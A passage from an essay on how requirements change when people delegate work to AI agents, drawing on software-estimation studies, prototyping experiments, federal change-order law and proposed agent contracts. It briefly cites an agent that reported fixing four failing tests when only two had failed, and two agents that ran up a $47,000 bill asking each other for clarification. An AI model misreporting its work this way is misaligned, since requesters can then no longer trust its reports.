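This flaw is worse in the most famous statistics on software failure. The Standish Group (1995), a research firm, reported that companies would cancel 31.1% of projects before completion and that another 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates, which, read literally, is an overrun of 89%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006) treat the figure as an average overrun of 189% and give reasons to doubt it. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, the same two researchers quote it as 89% and compare it with average overruns of 30 to 40% in other surveys, where 60 to 80% of projects had overruns.

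Eveleens and Verhoef, in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object that Standish judged success only by how closely a project matched its estimates of cost, time and functionality. By that standard, a project can stop counting as a success because the client added a feature halfway through, even if the client gladly paid for it. The Standish figures therefore can't show whether changes in requirements do harm.

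### What a late correction costs

Engineers have long justified careful specification by saying that an error costs many times more to fix late than early. They usually cite Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). A chart in the book, based on large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, shows the relative cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery. The cost rises less steeply for small projects.

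Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced nearly every citation of the effect to that book or to related work by Boehm. The original studies did not publish their data points, and at least two do not make clear whether "cost" meant effort or money. One later paper listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but according to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's used real project data and several of the others were made-up examples.

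Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their time by the minute, along with the stage at which each defect entered the product and the stage at which someone removed it. The times cover analysing the problem, repairing it and checking the repair. For defects introduced at the requirements stage, they were:

| Stage at which the team removed the defect | Median minutes | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
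|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant rise in the dataset was for defects from the planning stage, which took a median of 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

Menzies and colleagues report no evidence for the effect. Their results make a hundredfold increase before delivery very unlikely for projects like these, but they don't rule out a doubling or tripling. Repair times varied so widely that the tests could miss an increase of that size, and in every group of defects for which they report times in integration testing, the median was higher there than at the earliest stage.

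The two sets of results may not conflict. Boehm's steep line describes large systems, while the median project in the newer data lasted about two months and had a team of six or seven. All the newer teams also used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, personal reviews and inspections by colleagues, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding. Late fixes may have taken little effort partly because these teams had done the careful early work that people use Boehm's results to recommend. Menzies and colleagues reply that the process mostly improves record-keeping and is not radical enough to remove such a large effect. Two of them worked for the institute that developed the process, which they disclose.

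Their data also don't cover the period after delivery. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba told an earlier workshop that, on large projects, fixing a defect after delivery cost 117 and 137 times as much as fixing it early. They did not provide the underlying data.

Both sides of this dispute measured defect repair. In the newer data, a defect is something that someone must change to make the product correct. If the charity's manager decides after seeing a draft that she wants the gifts grouped by project, the draft had no defect by that definition. A new wish can require a different design, so it may take much more work than repairing the median defect, or it may take one line of code. GDS might have supplied direct evidence, but it did not formally analyze what each change would affect and could not reliably estimate the effort. Nurmuliani (2007), in *Investigating Requirements Volatility during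 Software Development Projects*, later studied the effort that changes required across two GDS releases.

### What carries over when an agent does the work

The causes on the requester's side should also apply when an agent does the work. Markets will still shift, and a treasurer may still disagree with a manager, however fast the agent writes code. If having more representatives does bring more conflicting wishes, it will do so on agent projects too. The peak in changes during the reviews at GDS also gives a requester a reason to read an agent's plan before the agent starts, since reading a specification seems to prompt changes while they are still easy to make.

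Monthly rates should not carry over to AI agents. They mix changes that depend on calendar time, such as a new tax rule, with discoveries people make as they work. Suppose an agent finishes in a day what used to take a team a year. Hardly any laws will change that day, and a rate of 1% a month would predict growth of only about 0.03%. But the manager still has to discover that a table of dates and amounts reads like a bill, and she may now make a year's worth of such discoveries in an afternoon. Anyone setting the interval between checkpoints should therefore use a rate per unit of work, which none of these studies provides.

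Another major cause of change at GDS was that developers understood more as they worked, and so does an agent doing their job. At GDS, a developer who wanted to change a requirement had to fill in a form for reviewers and approvers to consider. An agent that learns the same thing halfway through a job can build something different without asking, and the requester may never know there was a decision to make.

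The repair times apply least well to agents, because they measure human labour. An agent can quickly and cheaply edit the code, tests and documentation that a late change affects, so the main danger is that it misses a place and leaves an outdated requirement there. Checking the repair is harder to speed up when only the requester can judge the result. The manager may need as long to read a corrected report as she did to read the first one, even if the agent corrected it in seconds.

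## Experiments with prototypes and alternative drafts

At GDS, changes to the requirements peaked while people were reviewing the specification, but this doesn't show that the reviews caused the changes. Experimenters can test for causes more directly by giving similar people the same job and varying what they see and when. Most of these experiments used prototypes, which are early versions that people build to learn from and may throw away. The experiments were small, and most participants were students.

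### Teams that prototyped and teams that specified

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) describes a 1982 experiment in which seven teams of graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the same program, a tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and then a design specification. The other three wrote neither and showed a prototype in the fifth week. The course leaders commented on everything the teams submitted and later scored the finished programs.

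Kwan and Berry report in *Specify First or Build First?* that the prototyping teams spent an average of 325 hours and wrote 40% less code than the specifying teams, which averaged 584 hours. The specifying teams were slightly larger, but they still spent more time per person, about 212 hours compared with 139. The course leaders rated the prototyped programs easier to use and learn, and the specified programs more robust and better in functionality.

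Berry and Wing hypothesized that thinking through a problem a second time matters more than the method. If so, the two groups should have done about equally well, because both had worked through the problem before building the final program. The scores instead suggest that specifying and prototyping improve different things. But seven teams are too few to be sure. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience, and one such person could have shifted either group's average.

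The experiment also doesn't settle whether prototypes bring out requirements, because Boehm and colleagues measured quality, effort and productivity, not whether teams discovered requirements. The prototyping teams may have scored higher for ease of use because they learned from their prototypes how people wanted to work, or because most of the job was designing a user interface, which is easier to judge on a screen than on paper. They may have needed less effort simply because they had two fewer documents to write.

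Prototyping seemed to make teams more careful about extra features. Teams that wrote specifications would readily accept a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while teams that built prototypes would promise it only if there was time. Like the teams that wrote specifications, an agent that expands a one-sentence request into a list of sixteen features risks accepting too many, because adding a feature to a list takes almost no effort.

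Kwan and Berry also describe a study of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, in which MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti found that quality tended to be higher where customers had given feedback earlier. This fits the case for prototypes, but companies whose projects were going well may have had something to show customers sooner.

Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) noted that most writers agreed with the 1982 experiment's main conclusion, that different situations call for different mixtures of specifying and prototyping, but that few explained how to mix them. One of Kwan and Berry's cases combined the two. Daniel Berry was the customer for a drawing program, and he had its developer, Lihua Ou, write eleven versions of a user's manual before she built the program. She had planned to spend two months on requirements and spent nearly five, yet she finished the whole project in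 the planned ten months. Berry knew exactly what he wanted because he had already used prototypes by earlier students, so the manual alone doesn't explain why she finished on time.

### One design or three

A requester's approval of a draft may not tell the agent much. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested this in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006) with 48 students and recent graduates, using three paper designs for a touch-screen system that controls a house's temperature. All three had the same functions, but one used round dials, another drop-down lists and the third sliders on a timeline. Thirty-six participants tried one design each, and the other twelve tried all three. Everyone did the same four tasks, rated what they had seen out of 10 and gave an interview. The researchers analysed the comments from half of the sessions.

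| Design | Rating when seen alone | Rating when seen with the others | Positive comments per person, alone / with others | Negative comments per person, alone / with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 | 6.42 / 2.67 | 1.83 / 2.50 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 | 4.75 / 2.17 | 1.50 / 4.08 |
| Sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 | 5.83 / 2.33 | 1.92 / 5.08 |

People who saw all three designs rated each one lower and praised it less than people who saw only one, although the drop in the rating for the drop-down lists could be due to chance. Praise may have fallen partly because people had to divide the interview among three designs. That would not explain why criticism rose, but only the rise for the sliders was statistically significant. People who saw only the sliders rated them nearly 8 out of 10 and made three positive comments for every negative one. A designer with only that feedback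 would have had little reason to try another design.

The researchers also point out that none of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it, while three of the twelve who saw all three designs rejected one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those twelve people each had three designs they could reject. Each group viewed designs 36 times in total, and the difference between three rejections and none could well be due to chance.

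Tohidi and colleagues suspect that people felt freer to criticise when they could see that nobody had committed to one design. This may matter less when the designer is an agent, since the requester doesn't have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings. But if she sees only one draft, she still has nothing to compare it with.

Seeing three designs did not lead people to make more substantial suggestions, which surprised the researchers. Participants could say what was wrong more easily than how to fix it. An agent that shows one draft and asks "What would you change?" therefore relies on the requester for design ideas she may not have. To find out whether a different arrangement would be better, the agent should probably make that arrangement and show it to her.

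### Making several drafts before any feedback

In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010), 33 participants, none of them professional designers, each made five prototypes of a web advertisement for a design magazine and then a final version. The 17 people in the serial group received written feedback after each prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving feedback on all of them, then made two more and received feedback on those. Both groups had the same amount of time and feedback. An experimenter chose the feedback from a list of about fifty prepared comments.

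The researchers then ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace. Over the first five days, when the site showed the two groups' advertisements about equally often, the parallel group's advertisements received 44 clicks and the serial group's received 26. Magazine editors and advertising professionals rated the parallel group's advertisements 24.4 out of 50 on average and the serial group's 21.7. These differences are less certain than the reported significance tests imply, because the tests treat each click and each rating as independent evidence. There were only 33 advertisements, and one striking picture can attract many clicks.

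Many people in the serial group seem to have fixated on one idea, refining it without considering others. One explained, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea." Independent raters scored the similarity of the serial group's versions at 3.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the parallel group's. Eight of the 17 serial participants took the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did. But participants whose drafts varied more did not get more clicks or better ratings, so variety alone may not explain the parallel group's success. Dow and colleagues suggest that the parallel group also learned more by comparing feedback on several versions side by side.

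In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, Murphy, Floresca and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with 46 engineering students, who designed a device to launch a foam ball into a target. The researchers sent the designs to a 3D printing service and barred students from printing their own, to prevent extra versions. In the final contest, nine of the 23 students who had made prototypes in parallel scored any points, against three of the 23 who had made them one after another. The difference is only just significant by the usual test, and it isn't significant after a common correction for small samples. Dow's group found no difference in an earlier experiment in which people built containers to protect a falling egg. Overall, the evidence weakly favours making drafts in parallel.

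The students in Murphy's parallel group did not notice the benefit and said they would rather have been in the other group. How much a requester likes a process may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works.

An agent that makes one draft, gets comments and revises it is working like the serial groups. It won't take criticism personally, but it usually has the first draft in its context while writing the second, so it may keep an arrangement that nobody chose. These experiments tested making several drafts before getting feedback as one remedy for fixation, but only with human designers.

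### Using a model's drafts to settle a decision

Making several drafts used to be slow. Kolthoff's (2026) doctoral thesis, *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, argues that detailed prototypes of an app's screens draw better feedback but take a lot of manual work. He built tools that produce them from a written request, either by generating screens or by searching a collection of existing ones. In a test with 100 requests, a search tool that used the model GPT-4.1 to examine screenshots ranked a suitable screen first 87% of the time, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. At that test's rates, sorting 100 candidate screens takes about 12 seconds and costs 22 cents. The test compared screens with the words of the request, so it doesn't show whether a draft would bring out anything the requester had left unsaid.

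In 2023, Li and colleagues took an early step towards using models for that purpose with GATE, in which a language model questions a person or shows them example cases to learn what they want. With cheap drafts, an agent can settle open decisions like this:

1. List the decisions that the request leaves open, and pick the one where a wrong guess would cause the most rework.
2. Make two or three drafts that differ on that decision and are otherwise the same.
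3. Show them together, and tell the requester which parts are still guesses.
4. Treat her choice as evidence about that decision, and read her comments for anything else they reveal.
5. Update the requirements, keep the remaining guesses marked as guesses, and return to the list if another decision is worth her time.

Variety among drafts is useful only on the decisions that are still open. A model simply asked for three versions may return one idea in three wordings, and then the agent learns very little from the requester's choice. If the drafts differ in five ways, the agent can't tell which difference the requester cared about. In Dow's experiment, people with design experience made less varied advertisements than novices did, and their advertisements performed better, perhaps because the experienced group already knew which ideas to avoid.

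Suppose the charity's manager has decided to group the gifts by project, and the agent asks how each project's section should read. "Warm, but not gushing," she says, and she can't be more exact. The agent picks a donor who gave the school library $100 in May, September and January, and writes that donor's section twice:

- Draft A opens with the dates, the amounts and the total of $300, and ends by saying that the library bought books for two classrooms.
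- Draft B opens with the books and the classrooms, and ends with the dates, the amounts and the total.

The drafts have the same facts, length and layout. The manager picks B at once, because A still reads like a bill with a thank-you at the bottom. She then adds that the donor's total for the year must be at the top of the first page, since donors need it for their tax returns.

A new requirement emerges from her choice. She already had the one in her comment, since she would have mentioned tax returns if the agent had asked what donors do with the reports. The agent records Add(g7), that each section opens with what the gifts paid for, and Add(g8), that the year's total goes at the top of the first page. It does not record the length or the typeface as requirements, because she accepted those without choosing them.

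The agent can decide how much to trust her choice by using Bayes' rule to update its earlier estimate. Suppose it thought beforehand that there was a 40% chance that B was the version she would still want a week later. The table uses invented figures for how she might respond.

| What happens | Chance of this if she would still want B | Chance of this if she would want A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
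| She sees both drafts and picks B | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| She sees only B and approves it | 95% | 85% | 43% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84. In the second row, her approval barely changes the estimate, because she would probably have approved B anyway. The 85% stands for the kind of easy praise people gave when they saw only one of the thermostat designs. The agent would have learned more if she had rejected B, but with these figures that would happen only 11% of the time.

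A question that described both openings might have worked as well and taken her less time. In the earlier example about the reporting year, asking a question cost $10 and showing two sample pages cost $14. A model removes most of the cost of preparing the pages, but the manager still has to read every draft. Two drafts will often be enough unless the options are very different.

A model's drafts can also look finished from the start, so a requester may assume it is too late for large changes. Making the drafts rougher may not solve this. Tohidi and colleagues drew their designs by hand on index cards, and people still praised a design more when they saw it alone than when they saw it alongside others. Roughness also has drawbacks. Murphy and colleagues cite one study in which paper prototypes drew usability feedback comparable to that from detailed ones. But they also cite a warning that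 rough prototypes may exaggerate usability problems, and a study in which detailed prototypes led to more correct and confident decisions. Showing a second draft seems a better-supported way to indicate that a decision is still open.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), which examines how people communicate long tasks to AI, proposes matching the form of a draft to the question the AI needs answered. For example, to check the scope of a literature review, an AI might show a bulleted list of themes, with comments where it is unsure. This would give the user less to read and make the draft look provisional, but the proposal is untested.

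### What happens when people use these drafts

Kim and colleagues trained language models to help users discover what they want. The models trained on conversations with simulated users, who could express only the preferences they had already formed. A model earned a reward for each preference it brought out and was penalised for long replies. Related but wrong options also helped, because a simulated user who saw enough of them could begin to recognise what was missing.

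The researchers also tried instructing two untrained models to help users in this way. Qwen offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The researchers had designed the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions, which makes the drop less surprising.

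Their study with 75 crowdworkers avoids this problem. People doing writing tasks with the newly trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner than those using the comparison models, and some participants felt it anticipated what they wanted. It is still hard to tell from their satisfaction whether the model uncovered a preference they already had or gave them a new one.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Malleable Prompting, a system that turns phrases in a prompt into controls, so that "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter. The user adjusts these controls, generates a new draft and compares it with earlier ones. Twelve participants tried to reproduce target texts using both this system and ordinary prompting. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of the four target preferences with Malleable Prompting and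 3.31 with ordinary prompting.

Because the researchers had fixed the targets, those scores measure how well people reached a known goal. The evidence on discovery comes from the participants' ratings. They gave the system 6.00 out of 7 for helping them discover new preferences, against 3.08 for ordinary prompting. Eight of the twelve still saw advantages in ordinary prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Participants in *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of an email-writing tool, also liked choosing between alternative wordings when a passage felt awkward and they did not know how to revise it.

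All twelve users of Malleable Prompting valued a feature that adds suggested preferences to a short prompt. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a blog post comparing two phones, and the system changes this into a request for a funny post with a table. If she keeps "funny", we couldn't tell from her ratings or the finished post whether she did so only because the system suggested it.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) gives some reason to worry that a draft can sway the person editing it. Participants edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. They kept much of the text from one system's drafts. That may only mean the drafts were good, but participants also said that a draft led them to check and refine it instead of deciding for themselves what to describe. One preferred to work without a draft to avoid "bias for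 observation". Four participants said that low-quality drafts could take more work than starting from scratch.

When people check a draft instead of deciding what they need, they are most likely to miss requirements that the draft doesn't bring to mind. The charity's manager could check every sum in a donor's report without thinking about the trustees' list, where the anonymity rule applies. So when the agent already knows what information is missing, asking for it works better than showing a draft.

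People often ask an AI for complete drafts without being encouraged to. In the two writing studies in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 91% and 83% of participants asked for at least one. In the first study, 38% of all requests were for edits and 30% were for drafts, which seems closer to how the serial groups worked than to how the parallel groups did.

A requester could guard against anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by whatever she sees first, by writing down what the work is for before she opens a draft. The charity's manager might write "donors should see what their gifts did, and be able to do their taxes". Judging both drafts against that sentence might help her notice the missing total, even if neither draft put it at the top. This takes a minute, but it still needs testing.

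## What contracts and change orders teach about delegating to agents

Like the charity's manager, companies and governments that hire outside contractors have trouble with changing requirements. Because both sides have money at stake, they have developed written procedures for changing a job halfway through. Parts of these procedures suit agents well, but the procedures are designed for contractors who want to make a profit and whom the buyer can sue.

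### Statements of work and change orders

The statement of work is the part of a contract that sets out what the contractor will deliver and how the buyer will decide whether to accept it. If the charity hired a human programmer, the statement might list the manager's four original requirements and exclude everything else, such as sending emails. It would also give acceptance criteria, such as the total in each report matching the donor's rows in the spreadsheet. If the manager later asks for something more, both sides can see from the exclusions that it is extra.

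The contract also sets a price or a way to calculate one. Under a fixed price, the contractor pays for any overrun and keeps any saving. *U.S. Aeroteam, Inc. v. US* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, quotes the federal rule that a firm fixed price places "maximum risk" on the contractor. Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays for the hours worked and the materials used, often up to a ceiling. The buyer bears most of the risk, and the contractor has less reason to hurry.

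A fixed price covers only the job as first described, so any change to the job reopens the price to negotiation. Contracts that pay by the hour also need a procedure for changes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes* (2004) includes a clause under which the ceiling price, hourly rates and delivery schedule can be adjusted after a change.

A change order usually goes through four steps:

1. **Request.** The buyer or the contractor describes the change in writing.
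2. **Estimate of effect.** The contractor works out what the change would do to the price, the schedule and the rest of the work.
3. **Approval.** Someone with authority to spend the buyer's money accepts the change, rejects it or asks for a smaller one.
4. **Amended baseline.** The new requirement replaces the old one in the statement of work, and everyone judges the finished job against the new version.

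Buyers drop many changes at the second step, when they learn what the changes would cost. People often neglect the fourth step, and then someone keeps working from an old copy with an outdated requirement.

### The US Changes clause

The US government can change a contractor's work without the contractor's consent. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Changes-Fixed-Price* (2026) lets the government's contracting officer order a change in writing at any time, as long as it is "within the general scope of this contract". For goods made to the government's design, the order can change the drawings, designs or specifications, how the goods are packed or shipped, or where they are delivered. For most services, it can change the description, hours or location of the work.

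In return, the contractor is entitled to an "equitable adjustment" of the price, the schedule or both. The adjustment covers the effect on any part of the work, "whether or not changed by the order". If the charity's programmer worked under this clause and the manager moved the reporting year, the programmer could also charge for rewriting a test that the manager never mentioned in her order. The contractor normally has 30 days to claim, and must do the changed work even if the two sides can't agree on the money. For architects, engineers and other professionals, a variant of the clause also forbids providing services at extra charge without prior written authorization.

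The wording dates from 1987 and may soon change. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the government is carrying out its most comprehensive rewrite of these rules in over 40 years, and agencies are already applying revised versions while the formal process continues.

Officials sometimes ask for extra work without issuing an order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Court of Federal Claims Provides Guidance on Cardinal and Constructive Change* (2018) explains that the contractor can treat the instruction as a "constructive change" and claim an adjustment. Changes to an agent's job are often similarly informal, since the requester types another message.

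A change that goes beyond the contract's "general scope" is called a cardinal change, and it puts the government in breach. Courts have no formula for identifying one. They usually consider the change's nature, size and cost, along with the combined effect of all the changes on the project.

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Keeter Trading Company, Inc. v. United States* (2007) concerned a company that delivered mail to 250 boxes in and around Yellville, Arkansas, for $39,487.92 a year. The contract let the Postal Service impose a change only if it raised the company's pay by no more than $2,500. In December 2003 the Postal Service added 52 boxes and raised the pay by $1,087.56 a year. The company refused to serve the new boxes and argued that the work was worth more. The Postal Service agreed and added another $1,602.72 in a second order, for an "Insignificant Minor Service Change".

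The two orders totaled $2,690.28, which was $190.28 over the limit. The court accepted that about 10% more work did not necessarily look like a substantial change, but held that it was a cardinal change because it exceeded the contract's limit. The company was therefore entitled to stop work. The court added that the Postal Service could have ordered deliveries to the new boxes temporarily while it negotiated a permanent change.

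A requester could give an agent a similar limit. The agent would apply changes without asking until the total cost of rework passed, say, $50, and then check with her. The limit would cover the total because many small requests can transform a job even if none seems worth discussing on its own.

The size of a change also depends on how much work it undoes. In *Edward R. Marden Corporation v. the United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1971), a contractor had agreed to build an aircraft hangar for the Navy as part of a contract worth about $2 million. The hangar collapsed while workers were putting up the fourth of its twelve concrete arches, killing two men. The workers had released the arches before installing the steel tie rods that would hold the supports together. The contractor alleged that the Navy knew the rods had to be installed first but never said so in the specification, and that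 the collapse had cost the contractor an extra $3.7 million.

The court held that these events, if they happened as alleged, amounted to a cardinal change. The rebuilt hangar was presumably identical to the one originally specified, but the court considered the contractor's whole undertaking, not only the product. It did not decide whether the allegations were true, and an earlier board had rejected the contractor's case. If the allegations were true, the rule about the rods was a requirement disclosed late, and including it in the specification might have prevented two deaths.

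### Why contracts are incomplete and what changes cost

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation. The parties may not foresee a situation, or may think it too unlikely to write down. They may also want something no court could verify, such as a report that is "warm, but not gushing". Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under the Changes clause, the government decides what work to do but has to pay for its decisions. An agent's requester has the right to decide everything, but in practice the agent decides whatever she doesn't notice.

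*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models how buyers should deal with incomplete designs, based on private construction. The buyer chooses how comprehensive a design to pay for and how to pay the contractor. A more comprehensive design leaves less to renegotiate later. A fixed price rewards the contractor for cutting costs, but a change means haggling over a new price with a contractor who is already on the job. A cost-plus contract, which reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, weakens the incentive to save money but makes changes easier because the buyer has already agreed to cover the cost of extra work. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

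An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a fixed price would push the charity's programmer to work more efficiently and save $600. Each change would cost $250 in negotiation and delay under a fixed price, but only $50 if the programmer worked by the hour. The fixed price is cheaper if the number of changes is below

600 / (250 − 50) = 3

The manager made five changes before she asked for the thank-you emails, so an hourly contract would have been $400 cheaper than a fixed-price one. If better questions at the start had caught two of those changes, the two contracts would have cost the same. A fixed price can't make an agent work harder to keep the savings, so the main reason to accept the extra friction of a fixed-price contract doesn't apply to agents.

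Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated this friction for highway paving. Adaptation costs, the costs of disruption and renegotiation on top of the extra work itself, were 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, more than the bidders' estimated markups. The buyer pays much of this even if the job goes smoothly, because contractors who expect trouble allow for it in their bids. These estimates come from a model of how contractors choose their bids, so their accuracy depends on the model's.

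Anandasivam Gopal and colleagues studied 93 projects by one Indian vendor in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (2003). Uncertainty about requirements helped explain which projects had a fixed price and which were paid by time and materials. The type of contract also affected the vendor's profit. Because the two types were used for different kinds of project, it is hard to tell which works better just by comparing their results.

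US policy has recently moved towards fixed-price contracts. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) reports that they are now the "default and preferred contract type", and that some other contracts above certain values need written justification and approval from the head of the agency. This may save money on routine purchases, but if officials respond by fixing the price of complex work that nobody can yet describe, Bajari and Tadelis's model predicts expensive renegotiation.

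### Incomplete contracts and AI alignment

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this theory to AI. It compares an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to a contract, and argues that designers will leave things out of it for the same reasons people leave things out of contracts. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the designer never thought to mention vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase.

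The worker's contract doesn't mention the vase either. But law, custom and common sense add many unwritten terms to it, and workers who ignore them can expect trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't solve the problem just by writing better rewards. AI systems also need a way to learn and apply these unwritten terms.

Language models have since learned many such terms from what people write. If the charity's spreadsheet has a column headed "wishes to remain anonymous", a good agent should leave those names off the trustees' list without being told. Custom helps much less with the reporting year, because some charities use the calendar year and others don't, and it can't settle how to group the gifts. Unwritten terms can therefore fill in late-disclosed requirements that most people share, but the requester still has to tell the agent the rest.

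### Proposed contracts for agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes formal contracts for work that people and AI agents delegate to each other. Each contract would set out how to monitor and verify the work. It would also protect the party doing the work, with compensation if the task is cancelled and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. A changed specification is first on the paper's list of outside events that should make the delegator reconsider the arrangements.

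Tomašev and colleagues would also break a task down until someone can verify the result of each piece. That suits the arithmetic in the donor reports, but it would not have revealed that the first draft read like a bill. They accept that subjective tasks usually need repeated human feedback. They also propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks should be delegated without the formalities, because the contract could cost more than the task is worth. They have not tested the framework.

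*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) is mainly about limiting what agents spend. It cites a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Its contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, the skills the agent may use, a budget, a time limit, criteria for success and conditions for stopping.

In one of their experiments, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed solutions to 70 programming problems. Some worked under a contract with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision, while the others had no budget and up to six rounds. (Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text.) The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. A few sessions with very high token use probably account for much of the reduction, since the standard deviation without a contract was more than twice the average. The agents with a contract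 solved 37 problems, and the others solved 42. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

A contract in Ye and Tan's system starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends when the agent fulfils it, breaks it or runs out of time, or when it is cancelled. It has no stage for amendments. If the charity's manager added a requirement halfway through, the agent would still have the budget for the smaller job, and the system might halt it for doing what she had asked. The federal clause for hourly work avoids this by letting a change raise the ceiling price. Unless a change can also raise an agent's budget, the manager will have to cancel the contract and write another.

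*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a way to amend an agent's contract. Each rule has a permanent number, which is retired if the owner withdraws the rule, and any replacement gets a new number. This makes stale requirements easier to find, because a test that still cites a retired rule needs attention. An agent may discover that the data can't support a rule, but only the contract's owner can change it. Software that tunes the agent isn't allowed to change the criteria that determine its own score. Song gives worked examples but no controlled experiment.

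### An experiment with explicit contracts

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested whether agents do better with an explicit contract than with a good ordinary prompt. The ten tasks, on a program of about 600 lines, included fixing bugs, writing missing tests and correcting documentation. In one condition, the agent received the kind of message a competent colleague might write. In another, it received equivalent information as a contract that set out the objective, the exclusions, the files and commands it could use, the acceptance criteria and the evidence its report had to contain. A third condition, tried only four times, added a fixed template for the report.

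There were 64 runs on two models. Hidden checks tested the finished work, and three language model reviewers scored each result without being told which instructions the agent had received.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the hidden checks | 100% | 100% |
| Average score for evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Reports that listed the changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
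| Reports that stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Average tokens | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Average time | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

All the agents completed these small tasks correctly, so the contracts could not improve the work, but they did improve the reports. The evidence score was higher with the contract in 22 of the 30 matched pairs and lower in none.

This doesn't show that the contract format was responsible, because the contracts called for lists of files and limitations and the ordinary prompts didn't. All four reports written with the template had a section on remaining risks, because the template called for one, while none of the 60 written without it did. Adding "list the files you changed and any known limitations" to an ordinary prompt might work just as well. The reviewers were also from the same model family as the agents and may have had similar preferences about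 reports. The reviewers' decisions to accept or reject the work barely changed.

Nobody changed a requirement during these tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether change orders help. A list of changed files and limitations can help a requester notice decisions the agent has made for her. The list also needs checking, since one agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the mistake. The weaker model's reports improved more than the stronger one's, so newer models may gain less from a contract.

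### A change order for the charity

When the charity's manager moves the reporting year, the agent could draft this change order for her. The costs are invented.

| Item | Change order 3: donor reports |
|---|---|
| Change | The reports cover April to March instead of the calendar year: Replace(g2, g2′) |
| Reason | To match the charity's accounts |
| Effect on finished work | New totals, page headings and file names. One test needs rewriting. Each report will use two yearly sheets of the spreadsheet. |
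| Effect on other requirements | The trustees' list (g4) still covers the calendar year. Should it change too? |
| Cost | $2 for the agent's work, and ten minutes for the manager to check three sample reports |
| Acceptance tests | A gift on 31 March and one on 1 April fall in different years. The total of all the reports matches the accounts. |
| Approval | The manager's name and the date |
| New baseline | Version 4: g1, g2′, g3, g4, g5, g6 |

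The agent would then update the specification it works from. The question about the trustees' list is there because a change can affect requirements the manager didn't mention, a possibility the Changes clause covers. The second acceptance test may be even more useful. If the accounts include only money received, the test will fail the first time the agent runs it, and the manager will learn about the unpaid promises before the agent produces nine hundred reports.

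Much of the rest of a normal change order exists to settle who pays, and here agents are less like contractors. A contractor may bid low and hope to profit from the changes. An agent earns nothing from extra work, although the company that charges for its tokens does. But the contractor's financial interest also helps the buyer, because someone who expects to be paid for extra work will point out that a request is extra. An agent has no such reason, so a requester may not realise that a casual message has undone a day's work. The estimate of effect is therefore worth keeping even when there is no price to negotiate.

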